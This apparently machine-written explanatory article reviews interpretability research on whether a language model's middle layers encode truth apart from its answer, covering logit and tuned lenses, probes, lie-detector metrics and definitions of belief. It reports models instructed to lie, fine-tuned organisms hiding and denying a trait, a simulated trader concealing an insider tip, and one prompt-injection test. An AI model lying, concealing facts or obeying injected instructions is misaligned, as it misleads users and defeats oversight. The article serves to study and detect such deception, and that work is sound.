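# Do a language model's middle layers show what it believes apart from what it will say?

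## How does a language model get from its hidden states to an answer?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one small piece at a time. To choose each piece, a model runs through a fixed sequence of computing steps called layers, usually several dozen of them. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which anyone with access to the model's internals can copy and study. Some people worry that a model may give one answer while holding information that points to another. If the middle layers carry a signal about what is true, and that signal can differ from the answer, then reading those layers might expose a lie or recover a fact the model left out. Researchers disagree about how far such a signal exists, and much of the disagreement depends on details of how the model computes its answer.

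For example, a user might tell a model to lie and ask, "What is the capital of Australia?", and the model answers "Sydney". It answers "Canberra" whenever nobody asks it to lie, so in some ordinary sense it knows the fact, though it is harder to say what it would take to call this a belief.

### From text to scores

Before the model receives the text, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. That vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2, an older model, and over 250,000 in BLOOM (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*). In a chat model, some tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's.

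Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, which is the model's starting hidden state for that token. In one 32-layer model of the Llama design, the list is 4,096 numbers long, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). Each position in the text has its own hidden state, and every layer revises all of them.

A layer does this in two stages. Its attention heads go first and move information between positions: at the end of the prompt, one head may fetch something from the token "Australia" and another from the token "lie". Heads can look at their own position and earlier ones, never at later ones. Then comes the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*,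 describe a common reading of the MLP as a kind of memory, in which a pattern in the incoming state triggers the addition of stored content. Both stages add their result to what is already there. Writing h_l for the state after layer l, a_l for what the attention heads contribute and m_l for what the MLP contributes:

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

The state after the last layer is therefore the embedding plus every layer's updates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream and proposed treating it as a communication channel. Layers read from the stream and write to it, but the stream itself does no computing. Information from an earlier layer can reach a later one only through the stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition.

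After the last layer, a normalisation step rescales the numbers in the hidden state. The unembedding, a matrix with one row of numbers for each vocabulary token, then turns the state into scores. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the state and that token's row, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. If "Sydney" scores 14, "Canberra" scores 12 and every other token scores far lower, the logit margin is 2. "Sydney" is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "Canberra", and their probabilities are about 88% and 12%.

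The stream is a sum, and its dot product with a vector is the sum of the dot products of its parts. So if we hold the final rescaling fixed, the margin splits into one part for each head and each MLP. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, used this to find which layers push a model towards "True" or "False" when it answers honestly and when it lies. Attention outputs below layer 40 contributed almost nothing directly, and most of the direct contribution came from layers 45 to 75. The lower layers can still affect the answer indirectly, by writing information into the stream that the upper layers use.

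*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this single-stream design as standard for GPT, Gemini and Claude, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of its recent models. Some newer systems use a different design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that widens the single stream into several parallel ones and mixes them at each layer. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes a scheme from the Kimi team in which each layer takes a weighted selection of earlier layers' outputs instead of their plain sum. In *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), Peng, Rai and colleagues warn that most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not carry over directly to several. Nearly all the evidence on truth in the middle layers comes from single-stream models.

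### Earlier layers and earlier tokens

The hidden states form a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer, the first layer at the bottom. "Before the answer" can mean either at an earlier layer, lower in the same column, or at an earlier token, further to the left.

The first concerns depth. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, applied GPT-2's unembedding to its middle layers, as if the computation stopped there (the logit lens technique). For each answer, the paper recorded the layer where the correct token first ranked highest and the layer, often several higher, from which it stayed there. The second layer marks output commitment in the depth sense. With long prompts, the gap between the two layers was widest when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards,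 but the distinction applies to any model of this kind.

The other sense is time, and a real experiment has tested the Australian example. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model, to lie in one word about the capital of Australia, and applied the logit lens at every layer and token position. At the question mark, the late layers favoured "Canberra" with fair confidence, but the last layer predicted the marker that ends the user's turn. Two tokens later, at a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the late layers' predictions varied between "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth", and the last layer again predicted the next piece of the chat template. At the final token before the reply, the model settled on "Melbourne".

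"Canberra" came up in a column where no answer was due, so this sequence does not establish that the model thinks of the truth and then suppresses it. The right next token there was a marker, and the last layer supplied it. Huan and colleagues saw the same early appearance of the answer, and the same last-layer switch, when the model was telling the truth. The sequence shows that the true answer was present earlier in the text, but not that "Canberra" ever led in the column where the model chose "Melbourne".

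The columns are still connected. When Huan and colleagues switched off the MLPs in the lower half of the network at the template tokens, the model often went back to telling the truth. By blocking attention at the final position, they also showed that this position reads the results computed at the template tokens at around layer 13. Information moves right and up through the grid, because a head in one layer reads the previous layer's output at its own and earlier positions. It moves back down only when the model emits a token, which goes in at the bottom as new input. For a model that writes out a chain of thought before answering, "the answer was already settled" could therefore mean settled at layer 20 of the last column or two hundred columns earlier.

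### How a state can hold what the answer does not show

A model can compute something in its middle layers that makes no difference to the token it emits. The margin between "Sydney" and "Canberra" is the dot product of the final state with the difference between their two unembedding rows, so anything in the state at right angles to that difference doesn't affect the margin. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the unembedding mostly uses a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves the rest free to carry information between layers. What a layer writes stays in the residual stream unless a later layer removes it, and they saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this by writing the negative of what they read. A result can also be used at another position, as when the model looks up a fact at "Australia" and later positions fetch it.

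*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information that is available and information that is natively expressed. Information is available if a probe, a small classifier trained on the hidden states, can recover it. It is natively expressed if the model's own unembedding scores the right answer above the wrong one. The researchers gave the words "The keys to the cabinet" to an early training snapshot of Pythia-1B, a small model. The snapshot's own unembedding scored the wrong verb, "is", above "are". The unembedding from the end of training, applied to the same hidden state, scored "are" higher.

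Sometimes information about the right answer reaches the model's scores but does not change its output. The model outputs one token, typically the one with the highest score, so the text does not show whether another token scored nearly as high. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) explains that the final state determines the scores and the scores determine the top answer, so each step can lose information about the truth but cannot add any. In the paper's example, the right answer to a question is 0 or 1 with equal odds. The model always gives answer 0 a score of 0, and gives answer 1 a score of −1 when 1 is right and −2 when it is wrong. The model therefore says 0 every time and errs half the time, yet its score for answer 1 always reveals the right answer. A probe that finds the truth on a model's mistakes has thus outperformed the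 model's top answer, which is a much weaker baseline than its full set of scores.

None of this shows that the model uses the information a probe can find. To test that, researchers have to intervene, for instance by copying a hidden state from one run into another and checking whether the output changes (activation patching).

### Three patterns the evidence could show

Suppose a researcher reads the last column before the reply, layer by layer, while the model prepares to say "Sydney".

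The middle layers might favor "Canberra" before later layers override it. Something like this happens in a setting that doesn't involve lying. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi and colleagues (2023) gave models a series of worked examples with wrong answers and found that the final layers made the models' predictions less accurate than they had been in the middle of the network.

Or the states might hold both items at once, Canberra as the fact and Sydney as the thing to say, in different directions and perhaps up to the last layer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a case that fits, though it concerns errors, not lies. In one setting, when the model answered wrongly, a probe on the final layer still identified the right answer 73.9% of the time, where chance was about 2%.

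The remaining possibility is that the states hold only the planned answer. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 97% on simple true-or-false statements when told to be truthful and 10% when told to answer incorrectly. Because 10% is far below what guessing would give, the model must have used the truth somewhere, but its states may encode the truth only through the planned answer. A single quantity that is positive for "say True" and negative for "say False" contains the statement's truth value, but a reader can extract it only by already knowing whether the model is lying.

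Long and colleagues also trained probes on those states and could predict the model's instructed answer well from the middle layers, best at around layer 14. They conclude that the factual signal survives the instruction to deceive. Their result does not establish this. Under that instruction, the answer is the opposite of the truth, so a probe that reads the truth and a probe that reads the plan would be equally accurate. A more informative test is to train the probe on honest runs and apply it to dishonest ones. If it still picks "Canberra" when the model says "Sydney", the states represent the truth separately from the plan. If it picks "Sydney", the result is harder to interpret, because truth and plan coincided in the honest runs and the probe may have learned to read the plan. What the states represent may also vary by layer. Campbell, Ren and Guo suspected that their model's late layers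 contained its response and that the best place to look for the truth was below layer 40.

A lie detector that compares the truth with the coming answer needs the two to be separate in the states it reads. If they sit side by side, the detector could work at any depth. If one overrides the other, it could work only in the right layers. If there is only a plan, the comparison would fail, and the detector would have to look for signs of deception itself. The same limits apply to getting "Canberra" out of a model that will not say it.

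### Scoring a detector

Studies of such detectors mostly report one of two numbers. For example, a detector might give three lies suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four honest answers scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUROC is the chance that a random lie scores above a random honest answer. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, and the lie scores higher in all of them except the one where it scores 0.4 and the honest answer scores 0.7, so the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

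Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold above which the detector flags an answer as a lie. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two of the three lies (67%) and passes three of the four honest answers (75%), so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 0.71. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the third lie without flagging another honest answer, which raises balanced accuracy to 0.88. The AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on how the detector ranks the answers. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore have mediocre balanced accuracy if someone sets the threshold badly, or sets it on one kind of text and uses it on another.

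Averaging the two rates matters when lies are rare. Among 1,000 answers with 10 lies, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.5. Balanced accuracy can also make a detector look better than it is. A detector that catches 90% of those lies and passes 90% of the honest answers scores 0.9, but it flags 99 honest answers along with 9 lies.

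## When does a model count as believing one thing and saying another?

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a language model as lying when it makes a false statement while believing it to be false. This is close to the usual definition of a lie, which is an assertion the speaker believes to be false. Everyday usage also requires an intention to deceive, but the paper does not, so a model that knowingly gives a false answer because its user asked for a lie is still lying, although it fools nobody. The paper also requires the model to know that the statement is false in the context where it makes it, a condition that some earlier studies leave out.

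*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on a narrower category, strategic deception, which it defines as systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. It focuses on this category because a capable model could use strategic deception to pass safety tests. A model can lie without deceiving strategically, but both require it to believe something other than what it says.

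A model can also give a false answer because it is wrong, for instance about an event after its training data ends. In that case its states don't contain the correct answer, so a detector can't find it there.

A model may also give a false answer by chance. Chat models usually pick each token at random, weighted by probability, so a model sometimes outputs a false answer even though it gave the true one a higher probability. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave factual records to two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and asked yes-or-no questions about them. When the sampling settings allowed the false answer to be picked, about one in five sampled replies was false, and in some of these cases the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

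Models give some false answers by reflex. Smith and colleagues describe a model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, and compare it to an opossum playing dead. The model probably has no view about what Alice will think. One way to check whether an answer is a reflex is to change what the listener knows and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Shkolnikov did this with a simulated stock trader that had acted on an insider tip and then had to report to its manager. When the manager did not already know about the tip, the preference for hiding it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. That looks like more than a reflex, though the effect nearly vanished in Qwen when the question was phrased negatively.

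Role-play is harder to classify. One prompt from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, casts the model as a secret service agent who must tell the President whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that it was, and included stage directions about its posture and gaze. The benchmark's rules count this as a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that it is one, because an actor who speaks a false line is not lying to the audience, and Gemini almost always dropped such roles when told that it could stop role-playing. But when a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a chat) told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. "Pretend you are Qwen" had no such effect. Smith and colleagues suspect that the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make its claim to be Qwen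 an honest mistake rather than a lie.

### Four conditions for calling a state a belief

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model cannot collect winnings from a bet and may not want them. But researchers can read and alter every number inside the model. They therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, which marks a claim as true or false and which the model uses in working out what to write. They set four conditions for this representation, each of which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

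The first condition is accuracy. On questions where the model ought to know the answer, what a probe reads from the state should mostly be true, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. This condition rules out states that carry little information about the world, but many states that track something other than truth also meet it, because on any usable set of test statements, "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and "believed by most Westerners". A probe by Azaria and Mitchell scored over 80% on common facts, then fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy is also impossible to check where nobody agrees on the answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) deals with subjective questions, so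 it had to use coherence and consistency instead.

Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with one another. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the denial as false, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference. The readings should also be consistent for combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". This excludes probes that respond to surface wording. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. For example, they can check that the state doesn't mark the number of stars in the Milky Way as both even and odd, though nobody knows which it is. But a probe that tracks "believed by most Westerners" would be about as coherent as one that tracks "true", so coherence cannot single out belief either.

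Uniformity means that one method of reading beliefs should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, a probe trained on known facts would be unreliable on unknown ones, where it would be most useful. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that there is already some weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction (the direction in hidden-state space along which true and false statements separate) seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein also admit that the condition is there for the interpreter's convenience, since a model could track truth differently for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense.

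The last condition is that the model must use the state to determine what it writes. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper for keeping dry in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it switches to the newspaper, that is evidence of use. This condition excludes information that a probe can extract but the model does not use. It is hard to test in general, because nobody has a good account of a model's overall procedure and because the same belief can lead to different behaviour. For example, a model could use the information that Canberra is Australia's capital either to answer correctly or to lie.

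Most probing results establish accuracy and, at best, some coherence. "Decodable information" describes these results more carefully than "belief" because it doesn't imply that the model uses the information. Some sceptics argue that a language model cannot believe anything because it only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means, since evolution selected humans for reproduction and humans still track truth. Herrmann and Levinstein also allow that no state in any model may meet their conditions for belief, in which case they would not find talk of beliefs very useful.

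Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, defend applying the word "belief" to models by predicting their behaviour, without examining their internals. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including stated probabilities, decisions and bets. They then tried to infer the model's degree of belief, as a single number, from some of the outputs and use it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Predictions for weak models were much less accurate. *The MASK Benchmark* similarly reports that larger models more often give consistent answers to related questions about a fact.

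This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful term for strong models, and Smolin and Wilder argue that categories such as deception need it. They grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. The more important limit here is that they gave the models no reason to lie, so one number could account for all the answers. The results therefore don't show that a model contains a second, contrary number when it says "Sydney".

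### A flat-earther, a green sky and a secret number

A model whose system prompt makes it a staunch flat-earther says no when asked whether the Earth is a globe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts this answer as a lie, even if it is faithful to the character, because it contradicts the model's default belief. The default belief is what the model's ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. In practice, the researchers ask the assistant each question five times with random sampling and discard questions where its answer is not the true one.

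They defend this choice on safety grounds, arguing that a user who reads the falsehood is exposed to the same error whatever the model's reason for writing it. The choice also makes lies easy to label. But it means using a different conversation to judge whether the model is lying. Cooney and colleagues want the model to know the truth while it is lying, and a default belief does not guarantee that, since the persona prompt may have temporarily displaced it. Researchers have to test whether the internal states of a model in character still represent the Earth as round, and von Klinski and colleagues found that many existing probes failed on such personas.

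Cooney and colleagues consider a different case, a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. The model may still believe the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It may now believe the sky is green. Or it may have learned to produce "green" after certain questions with no sense of asserting a falsehood. In all three cases it gives the same answer to the question it was trained on, so the evidence to distinguish them has to come from something other than that answer.

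Cooney and colleagues tested models trained to know the user's gender and deny knowing it. Such models are called model organisms, because researchers deliberately give them a hidden trait to test detectors on. One task was to translate into French a sentence in which the user went to a bakery, because the French verb form depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. On new tasks of this kind, an earlier organism trained to treat the user as female still assumed a man 23% of the time. The team's own organisms acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and in 78% when built on Qwen 3.6 27B. Even a model with a firm belief would not reach 100%, since a translator can sometimes avoid the gendered form. Acting on the trained gender in new tasks is evidence that a model has learned more than a narrow reflex. The team also surveyed seven families of existing organisms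 and found little evidence that most of them believed what they were supposedly hiding.

In the third case, a guessing game, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, asked ChatGPT's voice mode to think of a five-digit number and score their guesses. In all five games, it claimed to have picked a number but contradicted its own scoring. At the end, it either named a number that conflicted with most of its answers or said it had forgotten.

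The model had probably never picked a secret number. Its hidden states depend only on its fixed weights and the tokens so far, and chance enters only when it samples a token. Two games with identical text therefore have identical hidden states, which cannot contain different secret numbers. A system that keeps hidden reasoning from one turn to the next could store the number there, provided the model wrote it down.

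Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a model's later report of a choice as evidence that the choice existed earlier. To demonstrate it, Shkolnikov showed Gemma and Qwen ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked afterwards which they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten. In a second version, the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, and the models put about 99.9% of their probability on that number, so they can retain and report a choice that exists. Because a model's state is identical in every game, it might still have settled on the same number each time in the first version. This is unlikely, because its answers would then probably have been concentrated on that number, as they were on 8.

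Consistent answers would not have proved a commitment to a number either. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that picks no number and scores each guess so that at least one possible number still fits all its scores. Its games lasted 5.92 guesses on average, the same as an honest host's.

This affects the common practice of asking a model again, in an easier or more direct form, to find out what it "really" believed. The new question changes the model's states, so the reply shows what the model favours after reading that question. The objection is weaker for "Canberra" than for a secret number, because training stored the fact before the conversation began. It is still unclear whether the model was representing Canberra as the true answer when it said "Sydney". Shkolnikov accepts that models may have belief-like states and thinks evidence from hidden states is the right kind for showing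 that they do.

### Do beliefs hold still during a conversation?

Herrmann and Levinstein left open how stable a belief must be over time. Some reported instability is an artefact of how the models were tested. Luo and colleagues repeatedly asked models about a secret the models had supposedly chosen, and interpreted the changing answers as drifting belief. Shkolnikov reproduced the drift when no choice existed, and found that it almost disappeared when the prompt contained a choice.

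In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on a model's hidden states to tell its right answers from its wrong ones on the first turn of a conversation, then applied the probe unchanged after the user had replied. If the probe measured truth, its score for a wrong answer should have stayed low when the user just asked again. In Qwen2.5-7B, on questions the probe had not seen in training, the score for answers that stayed wrong rose by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score also rose when the model adopted a correct answer from the user, and fell when the user talked the model out of one. Tran concludes that the score follows the answer the model is sticking to, and calls it a "persistence readout" to avoid any psychological claim.

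The result held up on unseen questions in Llama-3-8B but not in the other four models that Tran checked this way. It is also weak evidence about the middle layers, because the probe read the last layer, where the state is presumably closest to the words the model is about to produce.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, examined the middle layers, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model questions with "Yes" or "No" already filled in and trained a probe to recognise the factual answer. After a few turns in which the user declared it "opposite day", the probe's readings reversed. The probe might have learned to detect which answer was appropriate, so they retrained it with opposite-day examples included. They then replayed a conversation in which an assistant comes to describe the spiritual power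 of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The new probe still worked on general science questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic it reversed again and classified the false answers as factual. This effect appeared about a third of the way up the network, as soon as a probe could detect factuality, and persisted through the later layers.

Lampinen and colleagues prefer to call this role-play. When the script had two models argue over whether they were conscious, the probe's readings swung back and forth with the speaker, which should not happen if the model has a settled opinion. Stories clearly framed as science fiction had much less effect, though their themes were similar. Because the probe read the model's state at the answer token, these results show how the model represents a given answer in context, not what it believed before choosing one.

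We could still speak of beliefs here and say that the character's beliefs changed while the assistant's default beliefs did not. Smolin and Wilder's results give some support to tying beliefs to a particular run. When they had a model reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in its stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning it had just written. But if the middle layers carry only the current character's view, a probe that reads "belief" perfectly will classify a character who sincerely believes the Earth is flat as honest.

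### Proving a hidden belief

Cooney and colleagues sort the available evidence into three kinds. Behavioural evidence is what the model says or does elsewhere, including in its written reasoning. It is the easiest to collect, but collecting it can create the belief being tested for. Supplying part of the answer at the start of the model's reply carries this risk, whereas supplying only "The answer is" is fairly harmless. Internal evidence comes from the hidden states, and so far it has rarely been reliable or general enough to settle a case. Instilled evidence comes from what the model was given in its prompt or training data. If the prompt states a plausible fact, or the training data repeated it many times, the model probably believes it. That inference is weaker when the claim is implausible or false, such as the claim that the sky is green.

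All three face a circular problem. To test a lie detector, researchers need examples they know are lies, so they must first show that the model believes the opposite of what it says, which is already lie detection. Their test sets can therefore contain only lies that some method has exposed, and they miss any lies that leave no trace. The choice of method also biases the results. Cooney and colleagues verified their organisms' beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning, and the detector that did best on them was the one that read that reasoning.

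The problem is less serious for an auditor who only wants to catch harmful behaviour, because the behaviour itself can serve as the label, but it is unavoidable for anyone who wants to claim with 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has some hidden goal. As a shortcut for ordinary facts, researchers usually keep the questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt and count a wrong answer under pressure as a lie. This is reasonable for a fact like the capital of Australia, but it assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes. The case of the Gemini model that mistook itself for Qwen puts that assumption in doubt.

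## What do the logit lens and the tuned lens read from a middle layer?

A language model normally applies its unembedding once, to the state after the last layer. Every earlier state has the same number of entries, so a researcher can apply the same matrix to any of them. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, did this to GPT-2 and named the method the logit lens. With W_U for the unembedding, LayerNorm for the rescaling before it and h_l for the state after layer l, the lens computes:

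softmax(W_U · LayerNorm(h_l))

This gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, as if the model had to answer after layer l. At the last layer it gives the model's real output.

In an invented example, a model has four layers, a hidden state of four numbers, and a vocabulary of three tokens, "the", "Canberra" and "Sydney". A user has told it to lie about Australia's capital. The unembedding rows are (1, 0, 0, 0) for "the", (0, 1, 0, 0) for "Canberra" and (0, 0, 1, 0) for "Sydney", so the first three numbers of the state are the three tokens' scores. The example leaves out the rescaling to keep the sums short.

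| Layer | Hidden state | "the" | "Canberra" | "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| 2 | (1, 2, 1, 5) | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 3 | (1, 2, 3, 5) | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 4 | (0, 0, 4, 5) | 2% | 2% | 96% |

At layer 2, softmax turns scores of 1, 2 and 1 into 21%, 58% and 21%. Belrose and colleagues call the sequence of these distributions across layers a prediction trajectory. Here the top prediction moves from a common word to the true answer and then to the lie. The fourth number could be the model's record that Canberra is the true answer. It stays at 5 to the end, but every row of the unembedding gives it zero weight, so the lens doesn't show it. In a real model, a large fourth number would shrink the other scores during rescaling, but it would not change which city scored higher.

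### Why the logit lens works at all

Nostalgebraist applied the logit lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. The earliest layers gave nonsense or simple guesses of the right part of speech, and the middle layers were often already close to the final prediction. After "model with 175", for example, the lens showed "million" at an earlier layer, and the model's final prediction was a comma. The actual next word in the abstract is "billion". Nostalgebraist describes the lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each step, using quotation marks around the word in the original post, and warns that the states probably hold other information that scores over tokens cannot show.

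One of its own examples supports this. The prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma". Yet the lens ranked the word low at that position until the last few layers. The model had kept the word in some form, at this position or an earlier one, but the lens did not show it as the coming prediction.

The design of these networks doesn't guarantee that a middle state will make sense under the final unembedding. In a thought experiment, nostalgebraist imagined a model in which every layer first rotates the state it receives and then does its usual work in the new coordinates. Such a model could give exactly the same answers as GPT-2 and hold the same information at every layer, but its lens readings would be gibberish. Two features of real models make this less likely but don't rule it out. Layers add to the stream instead of replacing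 it, which tends to preserve the coordinates, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. The logit lens therefore assumes that a concept in a middle layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) spells out.

### Where it fails

The logit lens's assumption is badly wrong in some models. Belrose and colleagues used the lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read, which is rarely a sensible guess at the next one. This happened in more than half the layers.

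They trace the trouble to two causes. Later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, so a lens that stops early omits a constant the unembedding relies on. The coordinates also drift, so the further apart two layers are, the more their states' patterns of variation differ, often with a sharp change at the final layer. The problem is worst in early layers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a state at layer 2 may hold mainly low-level information, such as a word's position, in directions that the unembedding doesn't read.

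There is also a bias, which matters for anyone who wants to call the readings beliefs. To measure it, Belrose and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. If p is the model's final distribution and q is the lens's, then

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log₂(p(v) / q(v)),

with the sum running over every token v. It is zero when the two agree exactly, and it grows fastest when the lens gives little probability to a token that the model strongly favours. In the invented example it is 1.8 bits at layer 1, 2.0 at layer 2, 0.4 at layer 3 and 0 at layer 4.

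To test for bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each distribution over a large body of text before comparing them. Averaging mostly cancels errors that vary from one passage to the next, leaving a consistent preference for some tokens over others. This bias was 4 or 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the outputs of a very small and a much larger Pythia model. A rational agent should not be able to predict which way its own beliefs will move, but anyone who knew the lens's bias could bet against its readings and win on average. Belrose and colleagues conclude that a series of readings with this bias cannot be interpreted as a belief changing in response to evidence.

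### The tuned lens

Their remedy was to learn a correction for each layer:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l · h_l + b_l)

The matrix A_l converts the state from the layer's coordinates to the final layer's, and the vector b_l adds the missing constant. Together they form an affine map. The model stays frozen during training. Training starts with A_l as the identity, so that the correction changes nothing, and then adjusts A_l and b_l on ordinary text to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. The target is the model's own final prediction, including any mistakes, rather than the true answer.

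The first test measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a prediction leaves open. On the Pythia models and the larger GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout, and its bias was much smaller. It also produced sensible trajectories for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, so a lens may work on a modified model without retraining.

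A lens could predict well by using information that the model doesn't use, so Belrose and colleagues ran a causal test. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions that most affected the tuned lens. They then erased each direction from the model's states by setting it to its average value, and measured how much the model's output changed. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This is good evidence that the model uses what the lens reads. It doesn't show that the lens reads everything the model uses, because the search started from directions that mattered to the lens, and the model was somewhat sensitive even to those that hardly affected the lens.

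The last major test was of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a model's input. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B nine question sets, with and without an added message telling it to ignore its other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the probability of each possible answer at each layer, then gave these trajectories to standard outlier detectors trained only on normal prompts. The AUROC was perfect or nearly perfect on five of the question sets. On SciQ, a set of science questions where the attack only cut accuracy from 96% to 63%, the AUROC was about 0.63.

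The comparison method in that experiment is more informative about hidden signals. It used no lens and instead measured how far the whole state at one middle layer lay from the states of normal prompts. It matched the tuned lens on the five easy tasks, and on another task, MC-TACO, it scored 1.00 while the best tuned-lens detector scored 0.74. The tuned lens was clearly better on only one task. So on MC-TACO the middle state contained clear evidence of the attack that did not appear in the answer probabilities. Evidence that a prompt is unusual is very different from a belief about the answer, but this is a direct example of a middle layer holding more than a lens shows.

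### A lens that goes straight to the answer

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, both lenses primarily estimate which token the model is likely to predict next. The tuned lens is explicitly trained to do this. In the invented example, the layer-2 reading, where "Canberra" leads, diverges most from the final answer. Training a tuned lens on runs like that would teach it to replace "Canberra" with "Sydney" as soon as the state contained any trace of the instruction to lie.

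In practice, researchers train the lens on ordinary text, where a model that represents Canberra as the capital usually goes on to write "Canberra". The correction might then learn to turn the fourth number into a higher score for "Canberra", and might still do so when the model lies. A tuned lens can therefore bring out some facts that the logit lens misses, but only facts that usually help to predict the output. Its reading would also look the same whether the state recorded the true answer or a provisional plan to say "Canberra".

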